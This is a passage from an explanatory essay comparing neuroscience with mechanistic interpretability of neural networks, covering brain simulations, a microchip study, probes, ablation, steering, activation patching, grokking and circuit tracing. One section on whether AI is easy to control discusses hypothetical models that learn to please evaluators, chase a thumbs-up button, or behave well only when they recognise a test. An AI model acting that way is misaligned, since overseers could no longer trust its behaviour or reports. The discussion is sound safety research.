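Mechanist philosophers might seem to offer a stronger defence. They hold that we explain something by showing how its parts and their organisation produce it. For instance, we explain how a heart pumps blood by describing how its chambers contract in turn while the valves stop blood from flowing back. A detailed model contains all the parts of the cortex in their places, so it looks like the perfect mechanistic explanation.

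Miłkowski is a mechanist, but he rejects this conclusion in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015). He compares Blue Brain with Spaun and argues that an explanatory model should include only the details that help cause the thing it explains. Modellers therefore have to decide first what they want to explain. If they don't, he warns, their model may become as complex as the brain. This problem is known as Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who simulated a business firm in the 1960s. Miłkowski's view is close to Gao and Ganguli's.

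Unlike people who care only about prediction, mechanists still want the parts of the model to correspond to real parts. The two-population account of the paradoxical effect meets this condition, since the cortex does contain excitatory and inhibitory neurons. An artificial network trained to predict the activity of a mouse's neurons doesn't meet it, however accurate its predictions are.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

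In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford considered how engineers might copy a particular person's brain accurately enough for the copy to behave like the original. They argued that the engineers would need enough information about the brain's parts, their connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but would not need to understand how the brain works at the higher levels. The engineers might therefore build a working copy without knowing how it produces intelligence.

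Some later results support them. Shiu and colleagues used their fly model to identify neurons involved in feeding, although nobody had built the purpose of any circuit into it. Blue Brain's columns responded to a whisker in roughly the right order, although their builders had no theory of what a column does.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to work out the brain's learning algorithms before anyone copies a brain, because the algorithms are much simpler than everything an adult brain has learned with them. Someone who knew the algorithms could build a machine that learns the same way without copying anyone's brain.

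The requirement for "enough" information is a second reason for doubt. Engineers have to know which details they can leave out, and if the first copy fails, they have to find the fault. Isbister and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with their silent model, but they knew what was missing. A copy of a human brain that woke up confused would be much harder to repair, since the fault could lie in any synapse or in something the engineers hadn't measured.

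Sandberg and Bostrom are right that it is logically possible to copy a brain without understanding it, and they could accept that engineers would need to know a lot about neurons and synapses. They would be wrong only if repairing a faulty copy also required knowing how the brain thinks. No one has copied a brain capable of enough thought to settle this.

### An exact copy of a games chip

The 6502 microchip is simpler than a brain, and it has been mapped and simulated. It was the processor in the Apple I computer, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires between the chip's 3,510 transistors. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and engineers know exactly how one responds to its inputs, so the wiring was enough to simulate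 the chip, including the voltage on every wire at every moment.

The group could do this without knowing what most of the transistors were for, much as Sandberg and Bostrom imagined for the brain. But their photographs didn't show one layer of the chip, so they had to infer another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage, from the circuit's layout. This took some knowledge of how such chips work.

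Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a simulated chip as a laboratory animal. Its three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulation ran about a thousand times too slowly and lacked the joystick hardware. The researchers simulated ten seconds of each game, enough for it to start up and draw more than 250 frames, and then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

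Jonas and Kording chose a processor because engineers can explain it at all of Marr's levels. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to a circuit that adds them, keeps the result, and fetches the next instruction. The adding circuit consists of simpler circuits that each add one binary digit, and these consist of a few transistors. Computer science students learn all this as undergraduates. So Jonas and Kording could check whether a method brought them closer to the right answer, which is impossible with a brain.

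### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often damage or silence part of a brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with every transistor in the chip. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
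| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Nearly half of the transistors were essential for all three games, and about as many weren't needed for any of them, at least until the first frame. The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the error is too small to matter.

Every transistor is part of a simple, general-purpose circuit, such as an adder. The 186 in the second row belong to circuits that happened to be necessary for starting one game but not the others. A researcher who didn't know this might report the discovery of "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly identified how each transistor's failure would affect these games, but it didn't reveal what the transistor does, and the results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

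### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording had earlier developed an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains the registers, and it found several types of transistor. One type stores information in step with the chip's clock, two mostly turn a signal into its opposite, and another controls the registers. These groups are real, but the transistors are all of one physical kind and the types differ only in their connections. Nobody could infer the chip's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions from the list of types.

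They also looked for transistors that respond to what is on the screen, as Hubel and Wiesel had looked for neurons that respond to edges. They counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors switched on clearly more often at a particular brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five they show in the paper have no direct role in setting the brightness. These transistors were probably more active during some stages of the game, when the screen was also brighter or darker.

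Several results closely resembled data from real brains. As in groups of neurons, most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the activity of 64 transistors together was far from independent. When the researchers averaged the activity over whole areas of the chip, as an electrode or a brain scanner does, each area had its own rhythms. These rhythms were a by-product of the chip's calculations, although neuroscientists have suggested that similar rhythms in the brain help its regions communicate.

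A method called Granger causality did somewhat better. It counts area X as an influence on area Y if the past activity of both areas predicts Y's activity better than Y's past alone. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of calculations. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong, it detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

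Finally, the researchers used the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once and looked for a few patterns that could account for most of it:

activity of all transistors over time ≈ W · H

Here W records how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern, and H records how strongly each pattern is present at each moment. They used six patterns because that made the results easiest to interpret, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Brain researchers would be pleased with results this clear, but learning that the chip has a clock and a memory doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

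None of these failures came from a lack of data or an inaccurate copy. The chip isn't too complicated to explain either, since a good explanation of it fits in a textbook. Jonas and Kording had everything a perfect brain simulation could offer, on a much smaller scale, but their methods didn't lead them to an explanation they already knew.

### How much a chip can tell us about brains

Jonas and Kording see little reason to think that any of their methods would work better on a brain. The obvious objection is that a brain isn't organised like a processor, and they list many of the differences themselves. Brains are noisy and slow, do many things in parallel, and evolved instead of being designed by a team. A typical neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor. But brains, like processors, have specialised parts and rhythms.

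That seems too pessimistic about the damage experiments. A game is a list of instructions in the cartridge, and the chip runs whatever list it receives. Nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, so we would hardly expect to find a Donkey Kong transistor. A brain's abilities depend on its own neurons and synapses, so damage to some of them is much more likely to affect one ability and spare another.

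An experiment with an artificial network supports this. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its units made it worse at faces but not at objects, and disabling others did the reverse. Damage to an early layer affected both equally. They were surprised to find a similar separation when they trained a network to recognise food, and other researchers later discovered areas specialised for food in the human brain. The damage therefore revealed something true about how the network is organised, and perhaps about the brain, but it didn't show how the units recognise a face. Jonas and Kording would call knowing where a function is located only the very beginning of an explanation.

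Another objection is that a good experimenter would have started with a hypothesis, and they did not. They largely agree. If they had suspected that the chip contains adders, they could have looked for one. They could also have run a program that only adds, so that a broken transistor in the adder would have produced wrong sums. Sanzeni and colleagues worked this way when they used the two-population theory to decide what to look for in mice.

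Gao and Ganguli offer a mathematical reason why recording more of a system may not help. They showed that when an animal repeats a simple task, the task limits how many independent patterns can appear in the averaged neural activity. A more varied task raises this limit, but recording more neurons doesn't. They confirmed the idea with data from monkeys that reached in eight directions. Their theorem concerns smoothly varying activity, so it doesn't strictly apply to a digital chip, but the chip had a similar problem. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the chip did little more than start three games, and they acknowledge that many of its abilities could not have shown up.

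These objections weaken the study as evidence about neuroscience in general, where researchers do use hypotheses and choose their experiments carefully. They don't show that a faithful copy is enough to produce an explanation. The hypothesis that the chip contains adders would have helped, but it comes from knowing what the chip has to do, and the researchers could not get it just by examining the copy.

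### Tests on networks with known answers

Lindsay agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems they can fully observe, but she prefers artificial neural networks to a chip because their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and because the networks learn their tasks. She and David Bau repeated the proposal in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), arguing that such tests would teach researchers most about the methods, but also about networks and brains.

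Unlike the chip, a trained network usually has no textbook explanation to check an analysis against. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know what they are supposed to find, as Jonas and Kording did, can easily steer an analysis towards the right answer without noticing. She would judge a method by whether it leads to a new experiment that comes out as predicted.

Lindsay gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy pictures. A method called demixed principal component analysis is meant to split the network's activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. The method has failed if it can't separate them. If it can, the researchers have an idea of how the network works, which they could test by removing the noise patterns from the activity. The network should then recognise the digits better. Lindsay wants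 researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and to publish the failures too, because otherwise only the successes would become known.

Her approach has a weakness, since a prediction can come true for the wrong reason, but it protects well against explanations that are merely satisfying. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who warned that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as "the pleasure of misunderstanding".

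According to The Transmitter, Lindsay's team found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects, then traced the flow of information and discovered that these units had nothing to do with the network's ability to recognise things. This casts doubt on a popular method in neuroscience, because neuroscientists have long assumed that a neuron which responds strongly to one kind of object helps the brain to recognise it. The chip's transistors that responded to brightness had been misleading in the same way. Since the problem also occurred in a network that is more like a brain, we can't dismiss the earlier result as a peculiarity of microchips.

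Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the kind of contest Einevoll and colleagues propose. Researchers often compare several artificial networks with recordings from a brain and conclude that the best match is probably the one built most like the brain. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with another artificial network, whose design they knew, and checked whether the usual comparisons picked out the right candidate. Sometimes they did, but the result also depended on factors unrelated to the design, such as the choice of pictures. The scores were also of limited use for identifying larger features of a network's architecture. A model could therefore win such a contest without being built like the brain.

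When neuroscientists can't account for a result, they often point to something they didn't measure, such as input from another brain region or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay notes that nobody can use this excuse with an artificial network. If researchers have recorded everything and still can't explain what the network does, better recordings won't help.

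## What full access to a trained network allows

A trained network consists of a short program and a long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. In the program, each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights of its connections, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights.

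A language model is a trained network that predicts text. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It usually has dozens of layers of units between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this to reverse engineering a computer program from its machine instructions.

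### A detailed brain model and a trained network

People who study trained networks have the same complete access that Blue Brain's researchers had to their simulations, and several further advantages.

| | Blue Brain's 2026 model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | estimated for most types of connection | exact values in a file |
| Missing parts | about two outside synapses for each one in the model | none |
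| Recording | every simulated voltage | every activation |
| Repeating a run | possible but slow and expensive | usually quick and cheap |
| Interventions | any cell, synapse or channel | any weight or activation |
| Finding better parameters | trial and error with an evolutionary algorithm | gradients, which cover all weights at once |
| What a result describes | the model, and perhaps a rat's cortex | the network itself |

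The most important difference is that a researcher studying a trained network experiments on the system she wants to explain. When she cuts a connection in a language model, she learns what the model does without it, and she doesn't have to ask whether a copy is faithful. Blue Brain's finding about layer 4 came from a simulation, so researchers still have to check it in living animals.

Companies keep the weights of many of their best models secret, so outside researchers often study smaller networks whose weights are public. If they then draw conclusions about a commercial model, they face much the same problem as Blue Brain did with the rat, because the network they studied may not match the one they are drawing conclusions about.

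Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the advantages of interpretability research over neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record every unit's response to millions of images without noise, and the units are unchanged when he returns to them. He also has the weights of the connections, which a wiring map like the fly's doesn't include. Neuroscientists are still trying to map the human brain's connections, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) put the number of its synapses in the trillions.

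Some networks also have far fewer different parts than a brain. Olah compares InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with the first visual area of the human cortex, which has roughly 150 million neurons. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its early layers contain only about 1,000 different neurons, few enough for a person to look at each one. Everyone who studies InceptionV1 also has an identical copy. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, whereas no two laboratories can record from the same mouse neuron for long.

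Gradients have no good equivalent in a living brain. The gradient of a score shows, for each weight, how much the score would change if that weight increased slightly. Finding this out by trial would take a separate run for every weight. A method called backpropagation calculates all the values together, in one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Training uses them to reduce the network's error:

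new weight = old weight − step size × gradient of the error

Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient of a chosen unit's response with respect to the input image. Starting from random noise, they use this gradient to change the pixels little by little until the unit responds strongly. The unit probably detects whatever appears in the image, such as a complete dog's head or only an ear.

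### Where exactness stops

Even with fixed weights, a language model doesn't always produce the same text twice. It usually chooses each token partly at random. A researcher can switch this randomness off, but rounding also causes differences, which are harder to deal with. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In a common format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The processors that run large networks split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how many other requests they are handling.

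The resulting differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, the model may select a different one on each run, and because each new token depends on the earlier ones, the texts can then diverge. Programmers can keep the additions in the same order every time, but this makes the computation somewhat slower.

Agents are harder to study. An agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to run programs, search the web or send messages. A developer who has kept a full record of what an agent did can feed the same text into the network again and recover the activations behind every step, apart from rounding. But she can't find out exactly what would have happened if the agent had taken a different step, because the websites, people and other agents it dealt with will not respond as they would have then. She can simulate them, but then she has to work out how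 closely the simulation matches the real ones.

### Reading, removing and adding

To record activations, a researcher runs the network and saves the values she wants. For a single token in a single layer of a language model, that can be several thousand numbers, written together as a. To check whether they contain a particular piece of information, she can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. For example, she might record a for thousands of true and false statements and adjust the probe's own weights, w and b, until

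p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The term w · a means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight and the results are added. If a were just the two numbers 3 and 1, w were 2 and −1, and b were −1, the sum would be 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and p would be 0.98.

If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain something that distinguishes true statements from false ones. That something may not be truth. It could be length, for example, if the true statements were also shorter. The network also may not use the information, just as the microchip's brightness-sensitive transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A probe therefore works best combined with an intervention. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, Marks and Tegmark first intervened in Meta's language model LLaMA-2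 to find where it represents truth, and then used probes to examine those places.

The simplest intervention is to remove a component, which researchers call ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do it, such as replacing the component's activation with zero, with its average value or with its value on some other input. The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose an activation is always between 4.8 and 5.2, and only the small variation carries information. Later layers may rely on a value of about 5, so setting it to zero could wreck the output even if the information is unimportant. Replacing it with the average removes only the information.

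Ablation can be very selective. Olah's essay describes how Bau and colleagues switched off some of an image generator's units and so removed trees and windows from its pictures. Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing network blind to one kind of enemy without affecting its other skills. But a component may still be important even if ablating it changes nothing, because later parts of the network can sometimes make up for the loss. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions this self-repair as a complication for any method that studies downstream effects.

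A researcher can also add something to the activations, which is called steering:

new a = a + α · v

Here v is a direction that stands for some concept, and α sets how hard to push. One way to find v is to subtract the average activations on other texts from the average on texts about the concept. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude with the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) reports that this version brought every conversation back to the bridge. Steering lets researchers control a model even if they don't know why steering works.

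A strong intervention can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that some experiments multiply a value by up to 15, and reports that many common interventions move activations outside their natural range. Blue Brain had a similar problem when it ran its 2015 column with a higher calcium level than a waking brain has. In both cases, the experiment may correctly show what the system does under conditions that don't normally occur.

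### Patching one activation

Activation patching avoids some of these difficulties by using activations that the network has produced itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. An example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses two inputs, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

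1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence (the clean input) and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence (the altered input).
3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

To measure the effect, let the score be the model's output for "Paris" minus its output for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 on the clean input, −2 on the altered input and 2.5 after patching. The usual formula, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies to multiple-choice questions, gives the share of the effect that the patch has restored:

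(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

The replaced activation therefore carries enough information about the landmark to move the answer three quarters of the way from Rome to Paris, at least in this sentence. A probe could not have shown this, because it doesn't change anything in the network.

The 75% figure depends on the choice of score. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, scores of 4, −2 and 2.5 correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of about 98%, 12% and 92%. The same patch then restores (92 − 12) / (98 − 12), or 93%, of the effect when measured in probabilities. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who reports one has to say which measure it uses.

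This also doesn't mean that this activation contributes three quarters of the effect. Suppose two components both carry the name of the city and either is enough for the right answer. Patching either one restores the whole effect, so the shares add up to 200%. If the researcher instead patches from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, replacing only one component's activation changes nothing, because the other still carries "Paris".

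The altered input determines which components the experiment can find. Some components presumably detect that the sentence should end with a place. Their activations may be much the same in both runs, so patching them would have little effect, even though the model could not answer without them. To find them, the researcher would need a different altered input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is made of".

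In practice, researchers repeat the experiment at many layers and positions and with many pairs of inputs. They might find that patching works at the landmark's name in the early layers and at the last word in the later ones, which would suggest that the information moves from one to the other. With 100 tokens and 80 layers, a complete search takes 8,000 runs for one pair of inputs. Gradients provide a quick estimate for all of them:

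effect of a patch ≈ (clean activation − altered activation) · gradient of the score

The estimate is good when the two activations are similar and can be poor when they are far apart.

Even a complete search mainly shows where the information is, but not how the model gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", and a successful patch can suggest the wrong route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation changed the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Other researchers dispute how often this happens.

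The same paper cites a more general warning from Sutter and colleagues. Researchers sometimes propose an algorithm and look for a way to match its steps to a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the matching method is flexible enough, it can match any network to any algorithm, so a successful match is no evidence for the proposed explanation. As with the lobster circuits, having all the data doesn't by itself narrow the possible explanations to one.

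### Access as a reason for optimism

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has argued that this kind of access makes AI much easier to control than people. She made this argument in September 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire* and developed it with Quintin Pope later that year in *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at about 1%.

Belrose compares training a network to bringing up a child. Parents can't see which neurons are firing in a child's brain or adjust its synapses, so they rely on good examples, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every part of a trained network, and they can use gradients to work out how to change each weight to get the behaviour they want. Belrose also thinks that gradient descent, the training method that uses these gradients, is almost impossible to trick, because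 the calculation includes everything the network computes. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve the network's performance in training, so she expects training to replace it with something simpler.

Belrose and Pope add that developers can reset a network's memory after each test, which makes experiments "perfectly reproducible". This is nearly true of a network tested by itself but much less true of an agent using the internet.

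Pope and Belrose call trained networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, would like everyone to stop using these terms because they mean different things in different fields. He thinks both sides can agree that developers can view every weight and run gradient descent, but may need decades to explain a single output. In his view, neither fact alone is a reason for optimism or pessimism.

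Belrose and Pope's argument is about shaping a network's behaviour, so the objection that access isn't understanding, though true, mostly misses it. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose wrote that the argument holds as long as developers align AI with methods that update the network directly, as gradient descent does. Developers can use these methods without knowing what any weight does, and they made most of today's language models this way. The main question is therefore how reliably training produces the behaviour they intended.

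Sam Marks, one of the two researchers who looked for truth in LLaMA-2, also commented on the post. He agreed that access is an advantage but doubted that it is enough. People judge a model's answers during training, and he worried that the model would learn to give answers that look good to them, including some with errors they don't notice. He also imagined an AI that knows its evaluators press a thumbs-up button when happy. If the button and happiness always go together in training, the AI could learn to pursue either one.

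Gradients can't settle whether a network learns to aim for happy people or for a pressed button, because both networks would get the same training score. Gradients measure how that score would change, so they don't push the network toward a change in the weights that leaves every training answer the same. Belrose relies on the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, but Marks thinks both aims may be about equally simple for an AI that knows enough about the world. Researchers would still have to find out which solutions training favours, because access to the weights doesn't show that.

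At this point, reading the network would help developers shape it. They could try testing the AI in a situation where the button and the happiness do not go together, but an AI that recognised the test might behave well only during the test. If developers could read its aims from its activations, they would not have to rely on its behaviour.

Byrnes objects instead that an experiment on the current version of an AI might not apply to later ones, because he expects the most powerful future AI to keep learning while it works, as people do. Belrose replied that developers can let the AI learn during the experiments and see what happens. That would work for changes that appear within the time and settings they test, but Byrnes is thinking of an AI that spends years in a job nobody anticipated, where its aims might change much more.

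### How long an explanation might take

To illustrate the problem of reading a trained network, Byrnes describes a model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. He thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". Aircraft designers can usually explain much sooner why a plane pulls to the left, and programmers can often explain the behaviour of ordinary software within minutes. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, was more hopeful. Based on the results so far, he expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than ten years, if AI companies didn't switch to an entirely different kind of network.

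Olah made the case for access again in 2026, in a talk to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, an account by a neuroscientist who attended, he began by listing his worries, including disasters caused by AI whose aims differ from ours. He then argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who can't explain a language model probably can't explain a brain either. The neuroscientist agreed that researchers can run far more tests on a language model than on a mouse, and answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

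Some people would look for the explanation outside the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording think a network is much easier to understand from the code that creates it than from its weights, and suspect that the same is true of brains and the rules by which they develop and learn. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly proposed explaining the "apple" output by finding the training examples that pushed the model towards that word. This would explain how the model came to output "apple" and let developers predict what would happen if they trained a new model without those examples, but not what would happen if they removed a component from the existing model.

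## How much has been explained inside trained networks

Researchers have explained a few tiny trained networks almost completely, and some behaviours of large ones in part. The best-known tiny network learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a chosen number P. We add hours on a clock this way, with P equal to 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

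### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used P = 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of them. The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it rather suddenly began to answer the rest correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers can't account for this, so the network must have learned a method.

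For example, if P = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To find 2 + 4, the method uses their positions at 144 and 288 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72, the position of 1. This is correct, since 6 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 1.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it combines them with the rules

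cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 2 + 4, the first rule gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (0.59 × −0.95) = 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(2π(6 − c)/5):

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The score is highest at c = 1, because 6 − 1 = 5 is exactly one full turn.

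With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about three degrees apart, and the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network separates their scores by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. On the first, each number is 14 places further round than the one before, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

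Nanda and colleagues found the method by noticing regular waves in the network's weights and activations, and then tested it. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each based on one circle, the network was as accurate as before. Removing any one of the five circles greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else from the output reduced the error by 70%.

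This is a full explanation, because a person can follow it and use it to predict the effect of a change. It also accounts for the leap. The team tracked the five circles during training and found that the method had formed gradually, well before the leap, which came when training removed the memorised answers. But they couldn't predict when another network would make the leap. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network only adds, and 79 of the middle layer's units didn't fit the formulas well.

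### Other networks, other methods

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock and reports that very similar networks tend to learn a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 2 and 4 with P = 5, this midpoint lies at 216 degrees. For 0 and 1, which also add up to 1, it lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 36 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, and networks often run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention (the part that moves information between tokens) can switch it from one method to the other.

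Prinz and colleagues found the same problem in their lobster circuits, where correct output did not reveal how a circuit produced it. With these networks, though, researchers can examine the inside of each one and find out which method it uses.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows down the possible answers until only one fits them all. This description covers more networks but omits the details that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, so predicting the effect of removing a particular unit still requires the more specific account.

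Networks that multiply seemed harder to explain, because they appeared to use every possible frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the way researchers had analysed them. With P = 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add their exponents, 1 + 2 = 3, and look up 2³, which gives 3. The researchers already had complete data, but they saw a few clear frequencies only after they arranged the numbers by exponent. This showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

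*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures, so the method isn't limited to networks that work with symbols.

### A readable stand-in for a language model

A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where both teams worked.

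A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers between them process each token separately. The team replaced only this second kind. Instead of ordinary units, the replacement has features, which are units that stay silent unless their input passes a threshold. In simplified form, it calculates

a = W_enc · x, with values below the threshold set to zero

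ŷ = W_dec · a

Here x stands for the original model's activations as they enter a layer, a for the activations of the features, and ŷ for the replacement's estimate of the layer's output y. In the full version, a feature can also contribute directly to later layers, which shortens the chains of steps that researchers have to follow. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce

(y − ŷ)² + λ · (a penalty that grows with the features' activity)

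The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most features inactive. The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Texas".

The imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, and their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. To exclude the easiest tokens, they included only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The error in reproducing the layers' outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku.

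To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model by adding back the missing part of each layer's output, as "error nodes", and copying the attention patterns from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the team has put the differences back, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

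The team then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. With attention fixed, the input to any feature t is a simple sum over the earlier features and other nodes s:

input to t = Σ a_s · w_st

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 5 × 0.6 = 3 units of input from a "Texas" feature, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node, which nobody can interpret. Half of its input then comes from "Texas" and a sixth from the error node. If the feature's threshold is 4, researchers can predict from the graph that switching off "Texas" will turn the feature off, because only 3 units of input remain.

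A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the less important ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, or it could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". Another led straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

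The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Activation patching could have produced the same switch, but the graph also identified the intermediate step and predicted what replacing it would do.

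Byrnes had guessed that it might take decades to explain why a model outputs "apple" and not "banana". This trace explains a similar choice, though only in outline. It doesn't show, for example, how the model retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or how much the shortcut contributes to its answers to other questions.

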